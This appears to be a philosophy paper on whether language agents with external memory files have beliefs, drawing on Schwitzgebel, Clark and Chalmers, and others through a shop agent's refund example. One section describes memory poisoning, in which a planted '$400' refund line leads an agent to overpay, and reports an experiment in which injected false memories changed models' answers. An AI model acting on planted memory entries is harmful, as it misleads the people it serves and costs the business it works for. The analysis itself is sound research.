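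*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) compares beliefs to personality traits in detail. People associate being hot-tempered with a cluster of dispositions, such as getting angry at small provocations and being slow to cool off, and someone is hot-tempered if they match the cluster well enough. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster a dispositional stereotype and thinks every belief has one. Each disposition in it has the form "if C happens, this person is likely to enter state S", just as salt is likely to dissolve if put in water.

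He sorts the dispositions into behavioural, cognitive (to draw conclusions, or to form new desires or habits) and phenomenal (to have conscious experiences). The stereotype for the belief that the shop agreed to refund $40 on order 4471 might include the following.

| Kind | If this happens | A believer is likely to |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The customer asks for the money | Order a payment of $40 |
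| Behavioural | The customer claims that the shop promised $400 | Reply that it was $40 |
| Cognitive | The manager wants the total of this refund and two others, of $25 and $15 | Conclude that it is $80 |
| Cognitive | The manager adds $20 to the refund | Conclude that it is now $60 |
| Phenomenal | The payment record shows $400 | Feel surprised |
| Phenomenal | The order comes up | Think silently, "That was $40" |

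The shop can test the behavioural and cognitive rows by sending the agent messages, but it can't test the phenomenal rows this way. The model may well output "That's odd, I have $40 here", but that output is behaviour, and Schwitzgebel means the feeling of surprise.

Drawing a conclusion presumably happens inside the agent, but Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* that the cognitive rows don't thereby bring inner representations back in. He treats words like "conclude" as placeholders. To have concluded that the total is $80 is to be in a state that leads to further things, such as reporting $80 to the manager. In principle, one could replace all such words at once with a long description of the behaviour and experience that these states lead to.

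No single disposition in the stereotype is necessary or sufficient for the belief. How much of the stereotype someone has to match depends on the context, and someone who matches only part of it may be in between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel also excuses some failures to match it. His character Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge but is too stingy to offer any to a thirsty guest. This doesn't count against his having the belief, and neither would his silence if speaking would set off a bomb. Similarly, the shop's agent might fail to pay $40 because the payment service is down.

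A dispositionalist could save any attribution of belief simply by excusing the cases that don't fit. Schwitzgebel considered a general rule excusing failures confined to a narrow range of circumstances, but concluded that it adds nothing to the phrase "all else being equal". He thinks we have to judge how widely the pattern breaks down and how much the breakdown matters. An agent that forgets the refund only when a customer writes in Latin fails in circumstances the shop will never meet. If it also forgets when a customer leaves out the word "refund", it fails in a good part of its everyday work.

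### Davidson and Dennett's interpreter

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett also explain belief through conduct, but they ask how someone could make sense of the conduct. According to their view, interpretationism, to have certain beliefs and desires is to speak and act in ways that an interpreter could see as rational given those beliefs and desires. Dennett wrote in 1981 that a system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. Davidson was especially interested in an interpreter who starts without knowing the speaker's language and has to work out the speaker's beliefs and the meaning of their words at the same time.

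Suppose an interpreter doesn't know in advance what an agent's numerals mean, and sees it write "40" for the refund on order 4471 and then pay $60. If this happened once, the best interpretation might be that the agent made a mistake. But suppose it also writes "20" when it pays $30 and "100" when it pays $150, and each customer receives the amount they expected. A better interpretation would then be that the agent's figures are in a unit worth $1.50, and that it was right about every refund. The evidence from the other orders changes what the interpreter should say the agent believed about order 4471.

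Dispositionalists can begin with one belief and list the dispositions that go with it, whereas interpretationists assign all of an agent's beliefs and desires together, choosing the set that makes the best sense of everything the agent does. The agent's rationality therefore matters more to interpretationists. If an agent's answers contradicted one another at random, an interpreter would have no good set to choose, even if some of the agent's habits were regular.

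Interpretationism can also seem too generous, since one could describe a thermometer as wanting to display the temperature and believing that it is 20 degrees. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give Dennett's reply that such a description shows belief only if it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does. We can explain a thermometer completely without mentioning beliefs, but the shop's agent is harder to explain that way. An engineer could in principle trace each reply through the retrieval formula and the weights, but anyone who wants to know what the agent will tell the customer tomorrow would start from what the agent believes about the refund.

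### Which belief sent Cynthia to the fridge?

In "Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!", Schwitzgebel attacks what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, in the spirit of Fodor and Mandelbaum. His blog post *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), an excerpt from the paper, lists four theses to which he thinks this view is committed:

- *Presence*: in standard cases, somebody who believes that P has a representation with the content P somewhere in their mind.
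- *Discreteness*: in standard cases, the representation is either there or not there. It isn't 23% present.
- *Kinematics*: rational actions come from beliefs and desires interacting causally because of their specific contents, and rational inferences come from beliefs interacting in the same way.
- *Specificity*: each action or inference comes from the activation of particular representations, as opposed to closely related ones.

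Schwitzgebel raises three problems for the view. The Problem of Tacit Belief is about which of many nearly equivalent representations a person has stored. The Problem of Indiscrete Belief is about gradual changes of mind and in-between cases. The Problem of Causal Specification is about which representations cause a given action.

Schwitzgebel's example is Cynthia, who gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She may have done so because she believes there is beer in the fridge. But she also believes that there is beer in the refrigerator door, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge, that there are at least three Lucky Lagers there, and that there is beer in the usual spot in the kitchen. He estimates the number of such beliefs by imagining that they can vary in nine respects, such as location, brand, price and number, with ten possible values each. This gives a billion contents, and Cynthia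 would readily agree to any of them.

If Presence is true and Cynthia believes all of them, she has a billion representations about the beer. If Specificity is true, some exact number of these, whether one, 37 or 814,406, were active just before she stood up. There would be a fact about which ones, and a sufficiently advanced "brain-o-scope" could discover it. We might then learn that it was wrong to say Cynthia went to the fridge because she believed there was beer in it, since the active representation was about Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. Schwitzgebel finds this correction absurd and compares it to insisting that the First World War had one cause, which a single sentence could state exactly.

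A representationalist might reply that Cynthia has one complex representation, something like an annotated map of the fridge, and that all the sentences are simplifications of it. Schwitzgebel answers that this gives up Presence, since the map doesn't contain each believed content separately. Cynthia would instead have to believe everything that follows from the map, which is too much. A map with a triangle on it implies that the angles add up to 180 degrees, but somebody who has never studied geometry doesn't believe that. The map would also be too large to bring to mind whole, so she would have to use parts of it, and we could ask again which parts.

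It is also unclear where the map would end. Cynthia knows there is ketchup in the fridge, that the fridge is near the kitchen table, and that the table came from Ikea. If each of these has its own map, the problem of near-duplicates returns. If the maps overlap, the representationalist needs a speculative theory of the overlaps. If they all belong to one enormous map of the world, that map is active whenever she thinks, and it no longer makes sense to talk about retrieving one representation rather than another.

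Schwitzgebel prefers to compare ascribing a belief to sketching the outline of a complicated shape. Several sketches of the same shape can be good, some more detailed than others, and nobody has to decide which is the true one.

The argument depends heavily on there being a billion candidate beliefs. Schwitzgebel gets that figure by treating everything Cynthia would readily agree to as something she has stored, and he sets aside the reply that most of these beliefs are tacit, meaning that she can quickly derive them from a few stored ones. If that reply works, there might be five candidates instead of a billion, and it would be reasonable to ask which one she used. So the Problem of Causal Specification is only as strong as his case against tacit belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum might also object that the argument has the wrong target, because several representations often act together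 and psychologists usually can't tell which ones are involved.

### The agent's retrieval log

Nobody can read off what Cynthia's brain retrieved, but the shop's program can log the exact wording of every line it copies into the context. When the customer asks about the refund, the log might list "Refund agreed for order 4471: $40" and "The customer on order 4471 prefers email to phone". Presence and Discreteness are almost trivially true of the file, since a line is either in it or not. If an employee said that the agent paid because its memory contained the sentence "We owe less than $50 on order 4471", the manager could check and sensibly reply that there is no such sentence, a correction that seemed absurd in Cynthia's case.

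The log shows that a line reached the model, but not whether it made a difference. The shop can also test this by deleting a line from the context and running the step again many times. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the agent pays $40 in 98 of 100 runs with both lines, in 98 without the email line, and in 2 without the refund line. The refund line then caused the payment. The results are harder to interpret if the file also contains "Customer accepted $40 for the cracked shade, order 4471". Deleting either line about the $40 may change nothing, while deleting both stops the payment, so we should say that either would have been enough. Ten retrieved lines can be kept or deleted in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which the shop could run overnight. Thirty lines have more than a billion combinations, but the shop would rarely need to try them all.

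Cynthia's problem comes back once the line reaches the model. Suppose refunds over $50 need the manager's approval, and the agent pays $40 without asking. The model may have used the content *the refund is $40*, *the refund is under $50*, or *this is a small refund*. These contents differ in the way *beer* and *Lucky Lager* do, and the log can't show which one the model used, because inside the model there are only activations.

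Schwitzgebel notes that Cynthia also relies on background beliefs, for example that she can walk on the kitchen floor. The agent likewise relies on the fact that a refund is money paid to the customer, not by them. The log doesn't list this, because it comes from the weights. So an agent with a log avoids the Problem of Causal Specification for what it wrote down about order 4471, but not for what the model learned in training.

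### Robots and "belief*"

Even if every agent had a complete log, Schwitzgebel would still have his main reason for preferring dispositions. Superficialism about a property is the view that whether something has the property depends only on its surface. A superficialist about cats, for example, thinks a robot cat is a cat if it looks and acts enough like one. Behaviourists and interpretationists are superficialists about belief, and so is Schwitzgebel, but he counts conscious experience and cognitive dispositions as part of the surface, though not neural states or low-level architecture.

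He introduces the surface as what we can readily observe. This fits language agents badly, because the memory file is the easiest thing about the agent to read, while finding out its dispositions may take hundreds of trials. But his defence of superficialism doesn't depend on ease of observation. He thinks we care about what people believe because we care about how they would act and what they would feel and infer.

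Schwitzgebel supports this with two imagined people. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan has all the same dispositions, but his mind has a different architecture. Suppose we therefore say that he only "schmelieves" it. We would then want a third word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and we would use it most, especially for new acquaintances whose architecture we didn't know. He concludes that this third word would mean what "belief" already means, or should mean.

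Jordan shares Trina's feelings, however, and a language agent may have none. For such systems Schwitzgebel proposes a new term, *belief\**, which covers the behavioural dispositions and those cognitive dispositions that one can define through behaviour, without any commitment about consciousness. A language model believes\* that P if, roughly,

1. it consistently outputs P, or something similar, when someone asks directly;
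2. it often does so when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
3. it rarely denies P, claims not to know, or denies what plainly follows from P;
4. when P and its other beliefs\* imply something that matters to its next output, it commonly draws that conclusion;
5. all this is fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

The shop's agent might pass the first test on the refund and still fail the third, if it tells customers it can find no refund whenever they phrase the question unusually. The conditions contain words like "rarely" and "commonly", and Schwitzgebel recommends asking whether the match is good enough for the purpose. A shop might reasonably accept a looser match for a $40 refund than for a $40,000 invoice.

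In his view, the models of early 2025 didn't generally meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 was inconsistent about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron and then, in the same response, listed the elements in order and gave the correct answer, cobalt. He thought the models did much better on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and that the situation was changing fast. Both models have since been replaced, so these results are more useful as examples of how to test for belief\* than as evidence about current systems.

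His other example is a nursing robot that remembers where a patient's pills are. If somebody secretly moves the pills, the robot will go to the old drawer, tell people the pills are there, and start searching when it finds the drawer empty. It would be natural to say that the robot believed the pills were still there. Schwitzgebel expects people to tire of pronouncing the asterisk and eventually drop it, which will change the meaning of "belief". In the present sense of the word, he says, such robots would be at best in-between cases of believers.

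### Narrow and wide verdicts on language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that all viable versions of narrow dispositionalism and interpretationism imply that language agents have beliefs. Wide dispositionalism includes conscious experience in the stereotype for belief, so an agent that isn't conscious could be at most a borderline believer. They doubt that the wide version is well motivated. As far as they know, Schwitzgebel has not argued that it explains more than a narrow version that includes cognitive dispositions. They add that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know that its members had beliefs while being unsure whether they were conscious.

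Schwitzgebel's later paper on superficialism contains a partial answer. We want to know what our friends inwardly think as well as what they do, and we would hesitate to say that somebody believed P if they outwardly affirmed it while thinking to themselves that it was false. This shows that *contrary* experiences count against belief, but not that a lack of experience does. An agent without consciousness isn't secretly thinking that the refund is $60. Schwitzgebel expects intuitions to diverge about beings that behave as we do but experience nothing, and he has no strong objection to a purely behavioural version of his view. The case for calling unconscious agents only borderline believers is therefore weaker than the rest of his view.

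### What one Valentine's party can show

The narrow verdict still depends on whether the agents have the right dispositions. To show that they do, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely mainly on Isabella's party in Smallville. They write that she met and invited every resident, which can't be quite right, since only twelve of them had heard about it. Her preparations are still some evidence that she had a desire and the beliefs that went with it.

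But dispositions concern what an agent would do in many circumstances, most of which never arise. Schwitzgebel says that a believer must have the pattern of dispositions robustly, across a wide variety of situations. To find out whether Isabella believed the party was on Valentine's Day, we would want to know what she would have done if a guest had insisted that it was the day before, or if the café had flooded that morning.

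If one agent acts as a believer would in 95% of situations and another does so in only 50%, a single success is 1.9 times as likely from the first (0.95/0.50), which hardly helps us tell them apart. Ten successes in independent situations are about 600 times as likely from the first (1.9¹⁰ ≈ 613). Isabella's invitations were not independent, since the program had put the same goal into her planning. The party is therefore stronger evidence than one success, but much weaker than the number of invitations suggests. The interviews that Park and colleagues conducted are better evidence because the questions varied, although the evaluators judged only how believable the answers were.

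Some researchers think that language agents usually lack these dispositions. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers wrongly presume that language agents can keep coherent goals and adapt across contexts. Agents inherit the weaknesses of their models, which invent facts, behave unpredictably, and give way to prompts written to get around their restrictions. This is a good reason not to assume that every agent has stable beliefs, but a model that invents court cases might still be consistent about order 4471. Narrow dispositionalism implies that a language agent *can* have beliefs, but we have to test a particular agent to find out which ones it has.

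### Do the two theories disagree about facts?

Suppose the refund line is in the file and the shop tests its agent with 100 differently worded questions about the refund. For 70 of them, the program retrieves the line and the agent gives the right figure. For the other 30, the agent replies that it knows of no refund. Many representationalists would say that the agent believes the refund is $40 and sometimes fails to retrieve the belief. Schwitzgebel would probably say that the agent is somewhere between believing this and not believing it. The two sides could agree on every test result and on what will happen with the next hundred questions, so they may seem to disagree only about the word "belief."

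A commenter called Devin took this position under Schwitzgebel's post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, proposing "cognitive states of belief" for the parts of the mind's machinery that interest Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, and "attitudes of belief" for what people ordinarily ascribe to one another. If both exist, the theories aren't competitors. Schwitzgebel agreed that there was a choice of terminology to make, but thought some choices were better than others. In his view, philosophers will talk past each other if they use one word for two very different things, and most of them are, or should be, interested in the surface. The argument about Trina and Jordan is meant to show this.

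Ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter. Krzysztof Posłajko holds that ordinary people think of beliefs as stored internal causes of behavior. Schwitzgebel replies that "she did it because she believed it" need not refer to a stored cause, since we also say that a glass broke because it was fragile. He suspects the everyday idea of belief contains conflicting strands and that we can make it precise in more than one way.

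The shop's engineers would have a practical reason to use the word "belief" for representations. Two agents might each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. The first has the line in memory, but retrieval often misses it. The second has no such line, so the model guesses from the customer's message. Their dispositions match, but the first needs better retrieval and the second needs someone to write the amount down.

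Whether human minds store and retrieve representations in this way is an empirical question, and Schwitzgebel calls his own answer a guess or bet. He thinks representationalists face a dilemma. If they say that a person has a stored representation whenever the person has the right dispositions, they are dispositionalists using misleading language. If they make specific claims about the mind's architecture, they run a real risk of being wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* treats a language model's internal representations and its dispositions to act as separate matters to investigate.

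Schwitzgebel allows that the remaining dispute may be minor for ordinary humans, whose representations and dispositions normally go together. In language agents they often don't, so it may matter which of them we call belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss theories on which knowledge is part of what makes a life go well, and they think language agents could have knowledge. Someone who accepts such a theory has to decide whether an agent that has stored a fact, and produces it 70 times out of 100, has that good. Replacing "belief" with two words would not settle this.

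## Whether the memory store is part of the believer

Representationalists require a believer to have an internal representation, so the refund line counts as a belief only if it is inside the believer. Dispositionalists have to decide whose dispositions to test. If the agent is only the language model, the file is a tool, and no belief about order 4471 has outlasted a conversation. If the agent also includes the program and the file, the line has been inside it for four days. Philosophers debated a similar question long before language agents existed, using the example of a man with a notebook.

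### Otto's notebook

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries with him. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They don't think it matters that the notebook is outside his body.

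One might reply that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about the street when he read it. Clark and Chalmers answer that we could say the same of Inga, that she believed only that the address was in her memory. They think the extra step explains nothing in either case.

They don't extend this to every written record. Otto's notebook has four features that matter:

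1. He uses it constantly, and he rarely acts on a matter it covers without consulting it.
2. He can get the information out of it easily.
3. He automatically trusts what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers were confident that information stored outside the head is more like a belief when it is reliably available, easy to access and automatically endorsed on retrieval. They were doubtful about a fourth criterion, that the person must have consciously endorsed the information in the past. They expected the internet to fail the test for most people, though some files on a person's own computer might pass.

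### The agent's store under Otto's conditions

The memory stream in Smallville seems to be in constant use, since the program searches it without waiting for the model to ask. In this respect it is more reliable than Otto's notebook, which he could forget to check. But an automatic search can still miss a particular sentence. When the shop's customer asked only how much longer things would take, the program searched the file and left out the refund line. An agent that has to request its own searches, such as one with Anthropic's memory tool, might also not consult its store at all.

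The condition of easy access is partly about being able to search again when the first search fails. If Otto can't find the museum under M, he can try A for art. A model in a Smallville-style agent receives one selection of lines and can't see what the program left out. A model that requests its own searches can try again with different words, so it is closer to Otto.

Whether the agent automatically trusts its records depends on the model. The program puts the retrieved line in the context, but the model may still output something that contradicts it. Models differ a lot in this respect, as an experiment with false memories shows.

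Past endorsement is the hardest condition to apply. Nobody knows whether language models have conscious states, so we have to drop the word "consciously". The refund line meets the remaining condition fairly well, because the model wrote it after processing the conversation. The first entries about John Lin's wife and son don't meet it, because they came from a biography that the researchers wrote. By this condition, John Lin could believe what he later observed about his neighbours but not that he has a wife. Feng and Liu note in *Redefining External Memory in the AI Era* that traditional accounts require a person to have recorded external memories intentionally, and they think personalized AI tools change this relationship.

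### Adams, Aizawa and Rupert

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa have argued against Clark and Chalmers since 2001. Their best-known objection is that Clark and Chalmers treat something as part of a mind merely because it is causally connected to one. A pencil is connected to the mathematician writing with it, but it isn't thinking that 2 + 2 = 4. Clark replies that he and Chalmers never took mere connection to be enough, and that their argument depends on what the notebook does for Otto.

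This charge is somewhat weaker when the store was there from the start. Otto had a mind before he had a notebook, so we can ask whether the notebook became part of it. The shop's agent never existed as an agent without its file. However, a critic can say that the model corresponds to Otto, since it works without a file. When Park and colleagues cut off the memory stream, the model still answered the interview questions, though less believably. Engineers also build the payment service into the shop's system, and nobody thinks it is part of a mind. So anyone who counts the store as part of the believer still has to show that it works as a memory.

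Adams and Aizawa also hold that genuine mental states have original meaning, whereas ink on paper has only derived meaning. This objection is stronger against agents. Otto's entries get their meaning from Otto, who is clearly a thinker, but the refund line may get its meaning only from the shop's staff, the customer and other English speakers. Clark has replied by imagining a Martian whose brain stores pictures of pages of text, which it can later recall and read. We would count the pictures as part of its memory, although the letters have their meaning by convention. The example only works if the Martian can read, so whether the reply extends to a language agent again depends on the model.

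Robert Rupert (2004) objects that we can explain Otto just as well, and less radically, as a man who uses a tool. He adds that notebooks don't behave like human memory. People remember words better if they thought of the words themselves, and what they have already learned can make it harder to learn and remember new associations. Otto's notebook shows neither effect. Clark replies that these are quirks of human memory which other kinds of memory could lack. Rupert's comparison with human memory would show at most that a language agent's memory is not of the human kind. That may be a reason to doubt that the agent has beliefs like ours, but it doesn't show that the believer is the model without its memory file.

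Engineers sometimes describe language agents the way Rupert describes Otto. According to *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), what current systems call memory is mostly external storage replayed into the prompt, which makes it retrieval and not retention. But Otto continues to exist between looks at his notebook, and knows that he has it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* describes a bare model as stateless, meaning that it turns prompts into responses and keeps nothing. Between two customer messages, only the weights, the program and the store persist, and no person-like user of the file is waiting for the next message. Rupert later proposed that a cognitive system consists of the mechanisms that persist and work together over many tasks. For humans this favours the organism, but for the shop's agent it seems to favour including the file.

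Another difference between Otto and Inga is that Otto has to look at his notebook, whereas Inga just remembers. There is no such difference in a language agent, because the retrieved line and the customer's message both reach the model as text. The model has to "read" the file, but it receives everything that way, so this doesn't show that the file is outside the agent. Receiving everything as text also makes the agent easier to fool, since a false record can look exactly like a genuine one.

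### A line that somebody else put there

Suppose someone outside the shop gets the sentence "Refund agreed for order 4471: $400" into the memory store. Unlike the log entry in which the customer claims that the shop promised $400, this line isn't marked as anyone's claim, and it has the same form as the lines the model writes. Suppose also that it overwrites the $40 line. When the customer asks for the money, the program retrieves the false line and the agent pays $400.

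On Clark and Chalmers's fourth condition, past endorsement, the agent didn't believe that the refund was $400, at least until it retrieved the line, because the agent's endorsement wasn't the reason the line was there. Representationalists would say that it did believe this, provided that the line had the role of a belief in the system. Dispositionalists would agree if the agent was also disposed to tell the manager that the refund was $400, to use that figure in its totals, and so on. The two theories therefore agree here, and only the past-endorsement condition gives a different verdict.

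The fourth condition is hard to defend in this case. Suppose a surgeon altered Inga's memory so that she remembered the museum as being on 51st Street. She would walk to 51st Street, give that address to friends and be surprised to find no museum there. We would say she had a false belief, even though she had never endorsed the address. Clark and Chalmers themselves mention memory tampering as a reason to doubt the condition. If the surgeon can give Inga a belief, it seems a stranger can give Otto one by writing in his notebook.

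However, the fourth condition also excluded much that nobody wants to count as belief. The shop's agent may constantly consult the delivery company's tracking page, reach it easily and always trust it. Without the fourth condition, everything on that page might count as one of the agent's beliefs, including the location of parcels it has never dealt with. One could replace past endorsement with the weaker requirement that the store be kept as this agent's own record. The tracking page would fail that requirement, but the planted line would pass, because it is in the agent's record and is an error there. Past endorsement could then matter for knowledge rather than belief. If the agent wrote a line after the customer accepted $40, that history might justify the line. The planted line has no such history, so it would be hard to call it knowledge even if it happened to be true.

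### How often false memories change answers

Sakib and Das (2026), in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, tested whether false memory entries change an agent's answers. Their agent could retrieve stored material before answering multiple-choice questions about machine learning, cybersecurity and computer networking. They recorded its answers, used earlier conversations to put false information into its memory, and then asked the same questions again in the same words. They ran the agent with four models and kept the rest of the design fixed. Out of 1,064 answers, 7.8% changed.

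The average conceals large differences between models. Converted from percentages into numbers of answers, the results were as follows.

| Model | Answers that changed, out of 266 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 20 |
| Phi3-14B | 57 |

One explanation is that a stronger model already has the right answer in its weights, so a false note doesn't change its answer. Phi3-14B's cybersecurity results fit this, since it got only about 60% of the questions right with a clean memory and later changed 34% of its answers. But on the machine learning questions from the same collection, it got about 95% right with a clean memory and still changed 17% of its answers. So the models seem to differ in how much they rely on their records as well as in how much information their weights hold.

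Sakib and Das counted every changed answer, whether or not it matched the false information, and some answers may have changed by chance. They also did not measure whether the program had retrieved the false entry. When an answer stayed the same, the model may never have received the entry, or may have received it and answered correctly anyway. In the second case, the false sentence was in the store and in the context but was not functioning as a belief, so most representationalists would agree with dispositionalists that the agent did not believe it.

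The questions also came from textbook subjects, which the weights contain a lot of information about. The weights contain nothing about order 4471, so nothing in them contradicts a false line about the refund. Even GPT-5.4 mini would probably follow that line more often than it followed false lines about networking, though this experiment doesn't test that.

### Candidates for the believer

A customer who writes "You agreed to $40 last week" doesn't need a theory of what "you" refers to. Loi (2026) observes in *This Is So Claude!* that people can refer successfully to the AI they talked to yesterday without knowing what would make today's AI the same one. Loi cites six boundaries that Douglas and colleagues distinguish for an AI self: the weights, one running instance, a collective, a lineage of models, a character, and a system together with the scaffolding around it. Douglas and colleagues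 also test whether models can adopt these boundaries when describing themselves. According to Loi, a model's adopting a boundary wouldn't show that it was the right one.

Chalmers took up the question in "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025). He uses the term *quasi-belief* so that he doesn't first have to settle whether language models have beliefs. A system quasi-believes that P if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes P. By this definition, even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment has some quasi-beliefs. Congdon objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) that the definition is too broad, since even ELIZA, a very simple 1960s chatbot, might qualify. The term is still useful for asking which entity would have the beliefs, if there are any.

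Chalmers rejects the model itself as a candidate for the believer because it is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. The refund case gives a simpler reason to reject the weights, since the same weights may be answering customers of many other shops that have no record of order 4471.

A particular machine is no better a choice, because providers spread one conversation over several machines and each machine handles many conversations at once. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is real and stays the same cart even though computers around the world implement it. But Chalmers prefers a *thread*, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation history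 of the one before. His reason is that a provider can switch models in the middle of a conversation, and the person still seems to be talking to the same thing.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) defend the virtual instance against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that only the transcript and the fixed weights connect one step of a conversation with the next, which is too little for a lasting mind. They reply that the model also carries forward activations from earlier in the conversation. By their count, when Llama 3 70B produces the 101st token (a word or piece of a word), it draws on 64,000 such links to earlier tokens. Some of these links seem to carry states that resemble beliefs and intentions.

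None of these links connects the two conversations about order 4471. When the customer returns after four days, the program builds a new context, and the agent's memory may link it to the first conversation by only six words of English, even less than Birch allowed. So on Beckmann and Butlin's view, the customer is dealing with a new virtual instance that has read a note from an earlier one. If the program builds a new context for every decision, as it does in Smallville, each character would be a long series of these short-lived minds.

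Chalmers's thread doesn't obviously last four days either, because the new instance receives a summary rather than the conversational history. We could stretch his definition so that reading a stored line counts as receiving history. But if the shop's agent handled fifty customers at once, and each conversation could read lines from the others, the threads would split and merge constantly. The agent with its store would then be the only thing we could easily follow over time.

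For Beckmann and Butlin, a persona is a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. They cite work by Lu and colleagues, who had models play 275 roles and compared the resulting activations. In Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between the roles. Beckmann and Butlin consider whether a mind defined by a persona would be the part of a conversation during which the persona is active, or everything in a given model that produces the persona, in every conversation at once. They think the evidence for sharp boundaries between personas is still preliminary.

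A persona might explain why the agent is polite to an angry customer, but it is a poor candidate for believing that the refund is $40, because two shops can use the same model in the same persona while only one has that line in its memory file. If the persona is one mind across all conversations, that mind may believe in one shop that the refund is $40 and in the other that there is no such refund. Beckmann and Butlin accept such contradictions and compare the conversations to branches of one mind with different experiences. Personas may still affect what an agent does with a stored line. Beckmann and Butlin report a finding by Lampinen and colleagues that a model's internal marker of whether a claim is true can vary with the model's persona, so a change of persona could lead the agent to treat the line differently even though the file hadn't changed.

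**The agent with its store** is the candidate that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume, and it is the best one for beliefs about order 4471. Nothing smaller has both the line and the ability to act on it over the whole four days. The choice matters more to representationalists, who need the line to be inside the believer. A dispositionalist could treat the file as part of the surroundings, as we treat the floor when we say that Cynthia is disposed to walk to the fridge, and say that this shop's installation of the model, with its file in place, is disposed to pay $40. But since they would have to mention the file every time, it seems simpler to count it as part of the system. This argument doesn't show that the agent is a single mind or a good candidate for having experiences.

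### Changing the model and keeping the file

Suppose the shop replaces its language model with a newer one during those four days and keeps the memory file. Beckmann and Butlin argue that changing models during a conversation replaces one mind with another, because the new model can't use the old model's activations and has to build its own by processing the transcript again. In their example, Claude is writing a line of verse that will end in "rabbit", and an internal state representing that word is already active before the line begins. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would get those two words but not the plan, and it might end the line with "habit". They describe this as an instant, wholesale replacement of mental states that happens for no reason the mind itself has.

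The stored refund line survives the change of model much better than the plan for the rhyme does. The activations from the lamp conversation would have played no part four days later even if the shop had kept the same model. Either model would receive the same line and compute new activations from it. So a change of model between conversations interrupts this belief no more than the ordinary gap between conversations does, if the new model responds to the line in the same way.

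The experiment by Sakib and Das shows that this isn't guaranteed. They changed only the model in an agent, and false memories altered between 1 and 57 of 266 answers, depending on the model. A shop that moved from Phi3-14B to GPT-5.4 mini could therefore keep every stored sentence and still have an agent that followed some of them much less. Differences also arise between instances of the same model, without any change to the weights or file.

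The past-endorsement condition gives an odd result here. If the believer is the model, the new model has never endorsed anything in the file, so no entry meets the condition after the upgrade. If the believer is the agent with its store, the agent did endorse the line, but with a model that the shop has since replaced. Representationalists who accept the larger system can say that the belief survives as long as the line keeps its role. Dispositionalists would question the agent about the refund again, and if it still passed, they would say that the belief had survived too.

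Both tests could fail without anyone editing the file. The old model may have taken "Refund agreed" to mean that the shop still had to pay. If the new model takes it to mean that the customer already has the money, the same words now give the agent a different belief.

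## Sentences that are stored but not used

Even if a shop never changes its agent's language model, a line in the memory file can fail to influence what the agent does. For example, a Smallville character called Tom had heard about Isabella's Valentine's Day party, and his memory stream contained an entry recording this. But when an interviewer asked him about the party, he said, "I'm actually not sure if there is a Valentine's Day party". He added that he needed to talk to Isabella about the mayoral election "at the party, if one is happening!"

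*Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior*, the paper that introduced Smallville, explains that the program retrieved the entry about what Tom and Isabella planned to discuss, but not the entry in which Tom learned of the party. So Tom was sure what he had to do at the party, but not whether it would take place.

### Three reasons why a sentence does nothing

Suppose the shop's agent tells the customer that it can't find a refund on order 4471, although the $40 line is in its file. The line is *unretrieved* if the program left it out of the context. It is *inert* if the program copied it into the context but the model gave the same reply it would have given without it.

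A stored sentence can also have no effect even when the agent gets everything right. Suppose the file contains "Card refunds take several working days". The model's weights already supply this information, so the agent would tell customers the same thing without the line. The line is therefore *redundant*.

| | Is the line in the context? | What the agent tells the customer | What it would say if the shop deleted the line |
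|---|---|---|---|
| Unretrieved: the $40 line | No | It can find no refund | The same |
| Inert: the $40 line | Yes | It can find no refund | The same |
| Redundant: the line about card refunds | Yes | The money will take several working days | The same |

A shop that tested its agent only by deleting lines couldn't tell these cases apart. It would also have to check the retrieval log and whether the agent's answers were right.

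A stored sentence can be idle in one conversation and active in the next. It can also be partly idle. The entry that the program did retrieve for Tom mentioned "the party", which would lead most people to conclude that somebody was planning one. The entry guided what Tom said about the election, but it wasn't enough to make him say that there was a party.

### Testing a sentence by editing it

Deleting a line shows whether the agent needs it. To find out whether the agent is responding to what the line says, the shop can change the content and see whether the agent's conduct changes to match. The size of the effect is a difference between two probabilities:

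E = P(A | s, c) − P(A | s′, c)

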